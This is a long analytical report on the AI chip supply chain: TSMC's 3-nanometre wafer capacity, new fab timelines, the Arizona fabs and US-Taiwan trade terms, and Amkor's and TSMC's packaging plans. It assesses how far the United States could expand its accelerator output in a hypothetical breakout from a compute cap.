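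Buyers also cannot secure more wafers simply by offering more money, because TSMC does not auction them. Wei told analysts in TSMC's July 2026 call that customers could not survive a sudden four- or fivefold price rise and that he did not want to drive them out of the market. TechNode reported an N3 price increase of at most 15 per cent for the second half of the year. CNAS adds that long-term contracts tie up much of the capacity, and that TSMC reserves some for steady customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, in case AI demand collapses. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more wafers.

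Weak phone sales could free some wafers without a bidding war. CNAS cites forecasts that expensive memory will shrink the phone market by 13 per cent in 2026 and the PC market by 11 per cent. But TSMC's revenue from phone chips rose by 10 per cent in the third quarter, according to 张. TSMC mostly makes chips for expensive phones, whose buyers care less about the price of memory.

### Converting 5-nanometre lines

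TSMC is also refitting some of its 5-nanometre equipment in Tainan to make N3 wafers. Capacity reports do not separate these wafers from other gains, but total growth in 2026 gives a rough upper limit on their number. N3 capacity rose by 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month that year although no new N3 fab opened, so the increase must have come from existing buildings, through converting equipment, running machines harder, moving some process steps to other fabs, and perhaps installing a few last tools where there was room.

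That is more than the roughly 36,000 N3 wafers a month that go to phones. Raising output from existing buildings therefore made more wafers available for AI in 2026 than diverting every phone wafer would have, but the increase took the whole year.

Converting 5-nanometre lines to N3 would reduce the output of other chips, because those lines are busy too, partly with Blackwell dies. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026. Converting a line that makes Blackwells swaps one AI accelerator for another, so a country trying to expand its AI capacity quickly would gain only by converting lines that make other kinds of chips. N3 also needs more extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) exposures than the 5-nanometre process, so a converted line probably makes fewer wafers than before.

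### Why a new fab takes years

Wei said in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that, as a rule of thumb, a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. CNAS puts construction at two to four years, and sometimes longer.

A fab needs a building before machines can be installed, and most of the difficulty in constructing it is in the cleanroom, where filtered air keeps out dust that would ruin the circuits. According to Chiam and colleagues, a lack of cleanroom space prevents TSMC from simply buying more machines for N3. In March 2026, they expected that TSMC would be unable to add enough capacity to meet demand for the next two years.

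Chipmakers also have to wait for EUV lithography machines. Before N3 production began, SemiAnalysis estimated that ten of these machines, at $150 million each, could support about 15,000 N3 wafers a month. At that rate, a fab making 30,000 a month would need 20 machines, costing $3 billion. Later versions of N3 use fewer EUV layers and so need fewer machines. An analyst on TSMC's July call said that ASML, the only supplier, had just announced an expansion of its EUV capacity for 2028. As with packaging tools, a government that wanted many more machines before 2028 would have to take them from another chipmaker.

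After the machines arrive, engineers install and tune them, then run test wafers until the results match those of an established fab. Customers check the chips before they accept them in volume. TrendForce cites reports that TSMC will finish the first building of its 1.4-nanometre fab before April 2027 and start mass production in the second half of 2028, at least 15 months later. TSMC has to introduce a new process at that fab, but copying an existing one isn't much faster. The building for TSMC's second Arizona fab, which will make N3, was finished by January 2026, and the fab should reach volume production in the third quarter of 2027.

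Reaching a good yield also takes time. The first version of N3 had yield problems, and most customers waited for a simpler version. A new N3 fab can copy the mature process, but its engineers still have to find the faults particular to their own machines.

Liu reported in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that TSMC announced the second new Tainan fab in October 2026, with production planned for the first half of 2028. That is only 15 to 20 months, much faster than under Wei's rule. TSMC had presumably prepared the site already, and the fab will join a cluster with trained staff and suppliers nearby. About a year and a half is probably the best case for new N3 capacity anywhere, and it applies only where most of the groundwork is done.

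Urgent demand speeds up capacity expansion slightly. According to TrendForce, TSMC was on course to reach 180,000 N3 wafers a month two to three months earlier than the market had expected, as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom pressed for wafers.

### Chips or power

The wafer shortage matters less if American companies lack the electricity to run more chips. CNAS argued in May 2026 that chip production had become a tighter limit than power and would stay so for at least a year. It accepts that power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025.

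CNAS relies heavily on what executives have said. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in February 2026 that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was chips again. But only nine of the 16 statements in the report's appendix name chips, wafers or memory as the problem, and four of those come from companies that sell chips or memory. In the others, companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft complain of too little computing power or capacity in general, which could just as well mean too few powered buildings.

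The report also shows that renting an H100, which dates from 2023, cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier. This is good evidence that computing power was scarce, but it doesn't show why. The rental price also covers electricity and the building, so a power shortage would raise it too.

Meta's handling of its old equipment is a better clue. A company short of power should retire old servers early, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. Meta instead decided to keep some older data centres running for longer, saying it could not buy new servers fast enough. The immediate cause was a shortage of memory.

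In January 2026, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that cloud companies had told him they planned their power supplies five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. These companies want more wafers, so they had a motive to say this, but by October TSMC had sent its own staff to check construction and power at American data centres. 张 records that the staff found the cloud companies well prepared. TSMC has good reason to check carefully, because it would lose a great deal of money by building fabs for chips that data centres could not power.

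There is still a serious case for power as the constraint. Dylan Patel's figure is 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt of Rubin chips. If AI takes 60 per cent of 180,000 wafers a month, the resulting chips need about 2 gigawatts of new supply every month, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. That rises to over 3 gigawatts with AI's expected share of the larger capacity in mid-2027. Microsoft was still naming energy as its main concern in late 2025. Local opposition is growing too. The investment research site I/O Fund reported in November 2026 that Amazon had dropped some data centres from its campus in Ashburn, Virginia, and that Loudoun County was about to vote on a 12-month pause in approvals.

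Chips seem to have been a tighter limit than power in 2026 for the industry as a whole, though not for every company and perhaps not by much. That judgement includes data centres abroad. CNAS warns that if the United States restricted chip exports to its allies, a shortage of powered data centres at home could become the limit again. If the United States broke out of a compute cap, it might want its new accelerators at home, where it could guard them and control their use, and it would then run into the power limit sooner. It could partly avoid this by replacing old chips with new ones in data centres that already have power.

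### Who allocates the wafers

TSMC decides who gets N3 wafers. Wei said in TSMC's April 2026 call that the company does not "play favorites among our customers", but Chiam and colleagues describe it as a kingmaker that clearly put AI ahead of consumer electronics in 2026. The allocation changes over time. In September, Chen reported that Amazon's chip design arm, Annapurna, had recently won more N3 capacity, though Nvidia and Apple still had the largest shares of TSMC's advanced capacity.

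In a breakout, the United States government would be asking a foreign company to put American AI first. The Defense Production Act lets a president require factories in the United States to fill government orders first, but it does not apply to TSMC's fabs in Tainan. TSMC is subject to Taiwanese law, and Taiwan's government takes an interest in where it builds. Focus Taiwan, the national news agency's English service, reported that the government had approved TSMC's new production plan after the company chose N3, its 3-nanometre process, for its second Japanese fab.

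The US government would have more influence over TSMC's customers. Nvidia, Apple, AMD and Qualcomm are all American, so the government could press a phone company to give up its N3 wafers to an AI chip designer. TSMC would still have to agree to the swap, and Taiwan's government could try to stop it.

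## TSMC's fabs in Arizona

The Defense Production Act covers foreign-owned factories on American soil, so the US government could order TSMC to put American AI chips first at its site in Phoenix, Arizona. It can only request this at TSMC's fabs in Tainan, Taiwan. TSMC has one working fab in Phoenix, is installing machines in a second, and plans many more. The working fab uses N4, a process in the 5-nanometre family, but most of the newest accelerators need N3.

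### Five fabs at different stages

| Fab | Process | Status in December 2026 | Tool move-in | Volume production | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | N4 | producing | finished | since late 2024 | about 20,000 (original plan) |
| Second | N3 | built, tools going in | late 2026 | third quarter of 2027 | about 30,000 (implied) |
| Third | N2 and A16 | under construction | September 2027 | no firm date | unpublished |
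| Fourth | N2 and A16 | site preparation under way in July | no date | no date | unpublished |
| Fifth | unconfirmed | ground broken on 4 December | no date | no date | unpublished |

A16 is a relative of N2 that supplies power from the back of the chip. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the tool dates, and 张's transcript of TSMC's October earnings call gives the second fab's production date.

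TSMC's first Arizona fab is producing chips and has a planned capacity of about 20,000 wafers a month. The second, with a planned capacity of about 30,000, has a building but no output yet. The rest of the campus is under construction or has only been announced. TSMC gave the figure for the first fab when it announced the project in 2020. The figure for the second is the remainder from a December 2022 projection, in which TSMC expected the two fabs together to make over 600,000 wafers a year, or about 50,000 a month. TSMC's website now lists only "tens of thousands" of wafers a month for the whole planned campus.

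The first fab's known customers are Apple, AMD and Nvidia. In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed the first US-made Blackwell wafer in Phoenix, and Nvidia announced that the chip had reached volume production there. Neither Nvidia nor TSMC publishes how many Blackwell wafers the fab makes. AMD has shipped millions of Arizona-made processors, according to *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026).

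Apple probably takes a large share of the wafers. AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) gives Apple's annual volume. The A16 Bionic, an iPhone processor that Apple reportedly has made there, measures about 113 square millimetres. About 540 dies of that size fit on a wafer, so 100 million a year would take about 17,000 wafers a month if 90 per cent of the dies work. Apple also reportedly has smaller watch chips made in Arizona. If its average chip were half the size of the A16, it would need about 8,000 wafers a month. The higher figure would leave only about 3,000 wafers a month for Nvidia and AMD on a line that makes 20,000, so either the average Apple chip is fairly small or the fab makes more wafers than originally planned.

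The second fab matters more for new accelerators because it will make N3 wafers. In 2022 TSMC planned to start production there in 2026, but it later postponed the start to 2028. Focus Taiwan reported in January 2026 that TSMC had moved the start up to the second half of 2027 because American customers pressed for it. The current target is the third quarter of 2027, about a year later than first planned.

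At 30,000 wafers a month, the second fab would add about a seventh to the 210,000 N3 wafers a month that TSMC expects to be making in Taiwan by mid-2027. Chiam and colleagues' estimate implies six or seven Rubins per wafer, so the fab could supply enough wafers for nearly 200,000 Rubins a month. But by Wei's rule of thumb, it will take one to two years to reach full output, so it won't get there before the second half of 2028.

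Sources disagree about when equipment installation will begin at the third fab. Focus Taiwan reported 2026, while Chen gives September 2027. The earlier date probably refers to the second fab, which was receiving its tools by October 2026 and should reach volume production nine to twelve months after its first tools arrived. The same interval would put the third fab into production in the second half of 2028, although N2 is harder to copy than N3. TSMC has publicly committed only to production by the end of the decade.

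TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on 4 December 2026 without giving a production date (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026). The first fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. At that pace the fifth would start volume production in mid-2030, though a faster build might allow a 2029 start. The campus will eventually use A14, TSMC's 1.4-nanometre process, but Deutscher found it unclear how many fabs will have it. AMD (2026) plans to use N2 there for its sixth-generation EPYC server processors, then A14 for future products. AI servers need CPUs like EPYC, but these will also compete with accelerators for Arizona's wafers.

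TSMC may build elsewhere in the United States. Wei said in October that a team was assessing Texas, according to 张, and DIGITIMES's *News tagged Arizona* (2026) lists a report that a Texas site could hold up to six fabs. TSMC was also discussing using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, if TSMC ran it. Neither project could supply wafers for a breakout in the next two years.

### December's $100 billion

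TSMC's official investment total for Arizona was still $265 billion after the groundbreaking, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). At the event, Wei announced an additional $100 billion for Arizona, and President Trump said this brought the total to $365 billion. TSMC then said the $100 billion was the sum Wei had already announced on the July earnings call.

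The July documents support the company's figure. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) reaches the same total of $265 billion by adding the original $65 billion, another $100 billion from March 2025 and the $100 billion from July. EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026) reported that the White House nevertheless repeated the $365 billion figure in a release on 5 December. No evidence of a third $100 billion has appeared.

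The number of planned fabs is also easy to overstate. The Department of Commerce counts 12 facilities: the six fabs and two packaging plants in the March 2025 plan, plus four new ones. *Taiwan’s chip superpower just pledged another $100 billion* (Chan, 2026) described all four additions as fabs for chips at 2 nanometres and below. But when an analyst on the July call asked Wei whether "four or more" included packaging plants, he said yes. The 12 facilities could therefore include six to ten wafer fabs.

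TSMC has no fixed timetable for spending the money either. When asked for one in July, Wei said "the schedule will depend on the market situation", according to TSMC's transcript. If AI spending fell, TSMC could slow down without breaking a public promise.

### A year of the first fab's output

Epoch AI estimated that the four big American designers used about 12 per cent of the world's 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers in 2025, or about 400,000. At 20,000 wafers a month, the first Arizona fab makes 240,000 a year, or about 60 per cent of what those companies used.

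If the US government ordered TSMC to use all of those wafers for Nvidia's B200, a year of output would be enough for 4.3 million B200s at 18 accelerators per wafer, or 360,000 a month. A single fab in Phoenix could then supply logic dies for more than a fifth of the 1.6 million AI chips that the world's data centres were adding each month in mid-2026. TSMC already has the masks and experience to make Blackwell dies there and could switch lines from Apple's chips fairly quickly, but the first additional accelerators would still take at least 16 weeks.

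A figure of 4.3 million B200s is surprisingly large for a fab that many people regard as a political gesture, but the real gain would be much smaller, because the fab already makes some Blackwells and the extra dies would also need memory and packaging. Epoch's figures imply about $3,100 of high-bandwidth memory for each B200, so 4.3 million would need $13 billion of it, over 40 per cent of the 2025 market. They would also take about 24,000 CoWoS wafers a month, and the dies would have to be flown to Taiwan for packaging until American lines are ready.

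The comparison with 2025 is also becoming outdated. Chiam and colleagues' estimates imply that AI chips used about a million N3 wafers in 2026, not counting any wafers used for Blackwells. The first fab's output equals less than a quarter of that number.

The Arizona fab's N4 process also limits which chips it can make. Engineers design each chip for a particular process, and TSMC can't print an N3 design such as Rubin on an N4 line. Nvidia would have to redesign Rubin for N4, which usually takes more than a year. The same circuits would not fit, because N4 packs fewer transistors into the same area and each of Rubin's two dies is already close to the reticle limit.

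An order to make accelerators at the first fab would therefore produce Blackwells, or other chips designed for the 5-nanometre family. Nvidia rates Rubin at about 3.5 times Blackwell's speed for training in its lowest-precision number format. By that measure, 4.3 million Blackwells would match the training speed of 1.2 million Rubins. A rack of 72 Blackwells draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so 4.3 million would need about 8 gigawatts, before cooling. They should still be worth having in a country with plenty of power and few chips, but many might sit in storage if data centres were already short of power.

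TSMC could in principle convert the first fab to N3, as it is doing with some 5-nanometre equipment in Tainan, but it has not announced plans to do so in Arizona. The conversion would also temporarily shut down part of the only working TSMC fab in the United States that can make Blackwells.

### The trade deal and the chip tariffs

The US government has tried to bring fabs to Arizona with subsidies and, more recently, tariffs. In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan agreed to a trade deal that cut the general US tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 per cent. In return, Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, including TSMC's spending, and Taiwan's government would back another $250 billion with credit guarantees to help smaller suppliers follow. The Department of Commerce's July statement calls the second $250 billion "additional Taiwan investment", which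 implies more certainty than a guarantee provides.

The terms for chips are based on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows a president to tax imports on national security grounds. A Taiwanese company building a fab in the United States may import chips free of these tariffs, up to 2.5 times the capacity it is building. Once the fab is complete, the allowance falls to 1.5 times the new capacity. The company pays a tariff on imports above the allowance, at a preferential rate during construction.

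For a fab of 30,000 wafers a month, for example, the company could import the equivalent of 75,000 wafers a month during construction and 45,000 afterwards. To keep the larger allowance, it would have to keep building. Even a company that met all of Washington's terms could import more chips from Taiwan than it made in America, which shows how much the United States still expects to import.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened 100 per cent tariffs on chipmakers that did not build in America. The tariff Trump imposed that January was much narrower. It charged 25 per cent on certain advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, but exempted those for American data centres. Its main target was chips that pass through the United States to buyers abroad, especially in China.

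It is debatable how much the tariffs contributed to TSMC's expansion. The Department of Commerce presents July's $100 billion as a result of the trade deal. Wei told investors that the money was for strong demand from American customers, and also thanked the federal government for its support. Both had reasons for their choice of emphasis. Apple, AMD and Nvidia want chips from Arizona, but TSMC could have supplied them from Taiwan at lower cost, so politics probably had a large influence on at least the location.

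Lutnick also said the aim was to move 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, who led the negotiations, replied in February that this was impossible because the industry had developed over decades and could not simply relocate.

### Keeping the newest processes in Taiwan

Taiwan's government limits which processes TSMC may take abroad. Officials used to describe the rule as N-1, which kept overseas fabs at least one generation behind the newest process in Taiwan. In late 2025 they described a stricter version, N-2, with a gap of two generations. The government can enforce the limit through its power to review large investments abroad. The government wants to keep the most advanced production in Taiwan to protect the economy and because many Taiwanese think this production gives other countries a reason to defend the island.

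Whether the Arizona fabs comply depends on how officials count generations. TSMC planned to start A16 production in Taiwan in the second half of 2026. If A16 counts as its own generation, N3 will be two generations behind when the second Arizona fab opens in 2027. If A16 is only a version of N2, N3 will be one generation behind until A14 enters production in 2028. TSMC has moved the second fab's opening to an earlier date, so it presumably expects the government to accept N3 there. Getting approval for A16 in the third fab could be harder.

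So far, the gap between Taiwan and Arizona has been wider than the rule requires. TSMC began making 5-nanometre chips in Taiwan in 2020 and N3 chips at the end of 2022. Arizona started making chips in the 5-nanometre family about four and a half years after Taiwan, and should start N3 after a similar delay. If the third fab opens in late 2028, the gap for N2 will be about three years. AI designers usually adopt a process a year or two after phone makers, so the delay affects them less. Even so, Arizona's first N3 wafers will come more than a year after Nvidia, Google and Amazon moved to N3.

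In April 2025 TSMC told investors that about 30 per cent of its capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond would be in Arizona once the campus was complete. It gave no year for reaching this target, which it set when the plan covered six fabs, before July's pledge.

The 30 per cent target is a share of capacity, so the number of wafers Arizona must make rises as TSMC keeps building in Taiwan. If nearly all the remaining 70 per cent were in Taiwan, Arizona would need three-sevenths of Taiwan's capacity. TSMC should be making 110,000 N2 wafers a month in Taiwan by mid-2027, and to match that share Arizona would need 47,000. If Taiwan reached 200,000, Arizona would need about 86,000, roughly the output of three fabs the size of its second one. Reaching 30 per cent would give the United States a large domestic supply of the best chips, probably in the 2030s.

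### Cost, yield and staff

TSMC's finance chief expects starting up overseas fabs to lower the company's gross margin by almost 2 percentage points in 2026, according to 张. That is roughly $3.5 billion of lost profit on revenue of about $176 billion, a total based on the company's quarterly results and forecasts. The effect should grow to 3 or 4 points over the next few years as more American fabs open. These figures include Japan and other overseas sites, so Arizona accounts for only part of them. TSMC can easily afford the loss, since its overall margin is around 66 per cent.

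The American subsidiary's profits have been erratic. They fell from NT$4.2 billion (about $130 million) in the second quarter of 2025 to NT$41 million (just over $1 million) in the third, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025). Investors expected the cost of the second fab to reduce profits until that fab began production. The journalist Tim Culpan reported another cause, a power failure at an industrial gas supplier that stopped the first fab that September and ruined thousands of wafers. By July 2026, Chen found, the first fab was contributing to TSMC's profits.

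Yield has been less of a problem than many people expected. Wei has said that the first fab's yields match those in Taiwan, according to t.media, and in 2024 the head of TSMC's American business said that early yields were about 4 percentage points higher than Taiwan's. Both are the company's own claims, but TSMC would struggle to hide poor yields from Apple, Nvidia and AMD, which have all praised the fab or increased their plans for it. The first fab's N4 process was already mature when it reached Phoenix, and the second fab will also copy a mature process, so the third, with N2, will be a harder test.

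TSMC needed many Taiwanese engineers to get the first fab running. In 2023 it postponed production because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. It flew in experienced technicians from Taiwan, over the objections of American construction unions. A year later, about half of the 2,200 employees in Phoenix had come from Taiwan, according to the *New York Times*. TSMC has since hired and trained more Americans, and Wei expects the finished campus to create 18,000 jobs, Reuters reported.

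To speed up construction in a breakout, the United States would need these experienced engineers again, but TSMC would also need them for its new fabs in Taiwan. Money could attract some of them, but Taiwan's government could restrict their departure if it opposed the breakout. Intel and Samsung have hired some former TSMC engineers, but probably too few to take over the work.

Permits and materials have also caused delays and raised costs. Wei said in January 2025 that every step in Arizona needed a permit and that approvals took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. TSMC had to work with local officials to write some 18,000 rules, at a cost of $35 million. Chemicals were so expensive in the United States that the company shipped sulphuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and drove it to Phoenix. Suppliers have since been building plants near the campus, but a fab uses hundreds of materials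 and spare parts, and a shortage of any one can stop a production line. Even if an emergency law shortened permitting, a factory for ultra-pure acid could not be built at short notice.

### Morris Chang's objection

Morris Chang, who founded TSMC and retired as its chairman in 2018, called the American drive to make more chips at home an expensive "exercise in futility" in a 2022 Brookings Institution podcast. He drew on TSMC's experience with its first American fab, which opened in Camas, Washington, in the late 1990s. TSMC expected costs there to be close to Taiwan's, but they stayed about 50 per cent higher even after years of changing managers and engineers. The fab made a profit, but TSMC never expanded it.

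Chang blamed the difference mainly on people. In Taiwan, talented engineers and technicians choose careers in manufacturing, stay for years, and come in to fix a machine that breaks at one in the morning. American engineers had moved into better-paid work decades earlier. He therefore expected subsidies to raise American output somewhat, but at costs too high to compete. On security, he argued that the money would be wasted if China did not attack Taiwan, and that if it did, the United States would have much more than chips to worry about.

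The evidence on cost since 2022 favours Chang's critics. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights estimated in 2025 that processing a wafer costs less than 10 per cent more in Arizona than in Taiwan, because most of the cost is for machines, which are priced the same everywhere. His estimate leaves out much of the cost of building the fab. Lisa Su, chief executive of AMD, which pays for the finished wafers, put the premium at between 5 and 20 per cent.

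Even Chang's 50 per cent premium would hardly matter for accelerators, since it would add only about $450 to the cost of a B200. Chang was thinking of a foundry business whose customers compare wafer prices closely. His objection still holds for cheap chips, but a government in a hurry to build AI systems would pay ten times as much.

The objection is stronger against complete self-sufficiency. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, estimated that making every region self-sufficient in chips would take at least $1 trillion of investment and raise prices by 35 to 65 per cent. TSMC's $265 billion pays for fabs and packaging plants in one American state, but not for the Korean memory, Japanese substrate film and Dutch lithography machines that accelerators also depend on.

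Chang's dilemma about war also leaves out the cases in between. Taiwan could be at peace and still refuse to give American AI priority, perhaps because it supported the agreement the United States had just left, or because China had threatened it. A blockade could cut off shipments for months without an invasion. In either case, 20,000 N4 wafers a month from Phoenix would help the United States, and the N3 wafers due from late 2027 would help further, provided the country could package them.

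## Packaging by TSMC and Amkor in Arizona

The United States cannot yet package the AI wafers made in Phoenix. When Nvidia and TSMC presented the first American-made Blackwell wafer in October 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S.* noted that the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. All of TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines were there. In April 2026, Nellis and Cherney of Reuters found that many Arizona-made chips still went to Taiwan. TSMC is now building a packaging plant in Phoenix, and Amkor, the largest American packaging and testing company, is building one in nearby Peoria. Neither company expects to start production before 2028.

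### The round trip from Phoenix

A Blackwell wafer spends well over six weeks in the Phoenix fab. TSMC then flies it to Taiwan, where packaging lines join its dies to memory and substrates. Epoch AI's estimates imply about ten weeks for testing, cutting, packaging and final assembly, not counting the flight.

Neither TSMC nor Nvidia publishes how long the journey takes. A cargo flight from Phoenix to Taipei takes roughly 15 hours, so with packing, customs and trucking, each leg probably takes between a few days and a week. Finishing the chips in Arizona would therefore save two weeks at most out of four months or more. Freight capacity isn't a problem either. A wafer weighs about 130 grams, so the first fab's planned monthly output of 20,000 weighs about 2.6 tonnes, a small load for one cargo plane.

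Sending dies from Phoenix to Taiwan for packaging is a small burden as long as Taiwan is accessible and willing to do the work. Otherwise, the Phoenix fab could keep making and storing dies but could not turn them into B200s.

Some weaker chips do not need to be sent to Taiwan for packaging. I-Connect007 notes that not every Nvidia chip needs CoWoS and gives the RTX Pro 6000 as an example. Like the L40S, this Blackwell card uses graphics memory and ordinary packaging, which companies in several countries can do. The United States could therefore already get some AI chips without Taiwanese packaging, though these chips are not well suited to training.

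### TSMC's packaging plants

The reported schedule for TSMC's packaging plants in Arizona has changed quickly. In July 2025 the Taiwanese financial site MoneyDJ reported that TSMC would not break ground until 2028, according to EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly to Break Ground on U.S. Advanced Packaging Plants in 2028*. A month later MoneyDJ reported that construction was planned for the second half of 2026 and production by 2028, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Fast-Tracks U.S. Packaging Plants for 2H26 Construction, 2028 Production* (2025).

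TSMC has kept to the faster schedule so far. Wei said in January 2026 that the company was applying for permits, and by April it had broken ground, according to *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*. Kevin Zhang, a senior executive at TSMC, told Reuters that the company aimed to have CoWoS in Arizona "before 2029". That means by the end of 2028, which agrees with MoneyDJ's second report. The date looks achievable, since TSMC has 32 months from April 2026, and its AP8 plant in Tainan seems to have taken about 16 months to go from an existing building to first output. But Zhang called the date a goal. According to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026), TSMC promised packaging on the site when it broke ground on its fifth fab in December, but didn't give a date.

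The expected type of packaging has changed too. MoneyDJ first expected the Arizona plants to start with SoIC, which stacks dies and joins their copper contacts without solder, and to add CoPoS later. CoPoS is a planned successor to CoWoS that uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers. In the August version, the first plant to open would also do chip-on-wafer, the first stage of CoWoS. In April, Zhang named CoWoS as a whole.

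It is unclear whether TSMC will also do the on-substrate stage in Phoenix. According to a later TrendForce report, Amkor will provide "back-end packaging and testing services" nearby from 2028. TSMC already divides the work similarly with ASE and SPIL in Taiwan. If TSMC and Amkor do the same in Arizona, a delay at either company's plant would stop accelerators from being finished there.

TSMC has not published the capacity of its Arizona packaging plants, and their number is uncertain. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) lists two, but some of the new facilities TSMC announced the same day may also be for packaging.

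Taiwan's investment regulator approved a $20 billion transfer to TSMC's American subsidiary for a wafer fab and a packaging plant, according to *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion* (Han, 2026). Because such transfers need approval, Taipei could slow later ones if it disapproved of an American breakout.

### Amkor's campus and the ten-year agreement

Amkor's chief executive, Kevin Engel, told a Morgan Stanley conference in March 2026 that the first phase of the company's Arizona plant would handle around 25,000 wafers a month at full scale, according to MarketBeat's *Amkor Technology Details $7B Arizona Expansion, Advanced Packaging Push Under New CEO*, an automated news summary. Amkor broke ground in October 2025 and expects to finish the building around mid-2027 and to install equipment and begin raising production in early 2028. The start of packaging has slipped from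 2027, the date given in December 2024 by Tom's Hardware's *TSMC is reportedly in talks with Nvidia to make Blackwell GPUs*.

In September 2026 Amkor announced a second phase and raised the planned investment from $7 billion to about $12 billion. Customers had already committed to more than the first phase's 33,000 square meters of cleanroom. The second phase will add 60,000 square meters. Construction will run from late 2027 to the end of 2029, so the new space probably won't produce much before 2030. If capacity grows in proportion to floor space, the second phase will add about 45,000 wafers a month.

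In June 2026, TSMC and Amkor agreed to a ten-year partnership in which TSMC will buy packaging and testing from Amkor in Arizona. SemiWiki reports that TSMC had never disclosed a contract this long with a partner before. But the companies' announcement (Amkor, 2026) describes a "collaboration framework" and gives no volume, opening date or type of packaging.

In an earlier, more specific memorandum from October 2024, TSMC planned to buy "turnkey" services from Amkor, meaning that Amkor would do the whole job. The companies named two possible methods, CoWoS and InFO, and left the final choice for later. InFO is a thinner package that TSMC developed mainly for phone processors. Both Apple and Nvidia have worked with Amkor on the plant, so phone chips and accelerators may share its production lines.

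| Project | Packaging type | Planned wafers per month | Production | Share of the CoWoS process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first plant | SoIC and CoWoS | unpublished | by end of 2028 (goal) | chip-on-wafer stage, perhaps all |
| TSMC, second plant | CoPoS (reported) | unpublished | no firm date, probably after 2030 | none, uses a successor method |
| Amkor, phase one | undecided in public, CoWoS and InFO named | about 25,000 | from early 2028 | on-substrate stage and testing, perhaps all |
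| Amkor, phase two | undecided in public | about 45,000 (by floor space) | probably 2030 | same as phase one |

The earliest date for finishing an accelerator without Taiwanese packaging depends on how TSMC and Amkor divide the work. If Amkor does the whole CoWoS process, the first finished accelerators could leave Peoria around mid-2028, after a production run of about eight weeks and some months of customer checks. If Amkor has to wait for TSMC's chip-on-wafer line, they are more likely to leave at the end of 2028 or in early 2029. In either case, large numbers are unlikely before 2029.

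### Packaging compared with Arizona's wafers

Arizona's planned packaging capacity is roughly large enough for its first two fabs. Amkor's first phase could package 375,000 B200s a month, at 15 per packaging wafer. Rubin's packages are larger, so only about 13 fit on a wafer in a simple grid, which leaves 12 after failures. The table shows the maximum each plant could supply if it worked only on accelerators.

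| Plant | Wafers per month | Accelerators per year |
|---|---|---|
| First fab, all B200 dies | 20,000 | 4.3 million |
| Second fab, all for Rubin servers | 30,000 | 2.3 million |
| Amkor phase one, all B200s | 25,000 | 4.5 million |
| Amkor phase one, all Rubins | 25,000 | 3.6 million |

The United States would need about 40,000 packaging wafers a month to package everything from both fabs, and Amkor's first phase would cover a little over 60 per cent of that. But Apple and AMD use much of the first fab's capacity. If half its wafers went to B200s, the two fabs would need about 28,000 packaging wafers a month, only slightly more than Amkor's first phase would supply. TSMC's own plant could probably cover the difference.

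These are upper limits. If Amkor gave half its lines to phone chips, its first phase would package about 2.2 million B200s or 1.8 million Rubins a year. Since the plant is in the United States, the government could use the Defense Production Act to make Amkor prioritize accelerators. The first phase's full capacity would still be only an eighth of the 200,000 CoWoS wafers a month that TSMC is aiming for in 2027.

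Timing is the more serious mismatch. The second fab should begin volume production in the third quarter of 2027, at least half a year before Amkor starts packaging chips in Arizona and perhaps more than a year before TSMC does. The fab's first Rubin dies will therefore have to go abroad for packaging.

### What would still come from Asia

Packaging in Arizona would still depend on imported parts. To package 375,000 B200s a month, Amkor would need 3 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or about 44 per cent of the world's 2025 supply. Most of this memory would come from South Korea. Amkor's customers usually supply the memory, and Engel said that Amkor cannot build the part if it fails to arrive, according to MarketBeat.

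Every accelerator also needs a substrate, and the United States makes very few of the large, dense ones that AI chips use. Ibiden of Japan is a leading supplier to Nvidia, and Unimicron of Taiwan is another major producer. Substrates need Ajinomoto's insulating film and a fine glass cloth that keeps them from warping. Another Japanese company, Nittobo, makes most of the cloth. Engel said that AI demand had made advanced substrates scarce but that the problem was manageable, partly because customers were arranging second suppliers.

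Japanese and Korean companies could in principle supply the substrates if Taiwan's were unavailable. They would have to raise output in an already tight market, and they could not send whatever they had in stock, because each substrate is designed for a particular chip. Nvidia could build up a reserve beforehand, which would be one of the easier precautions because substrates are small and much cheaper than the accelerators they go into.

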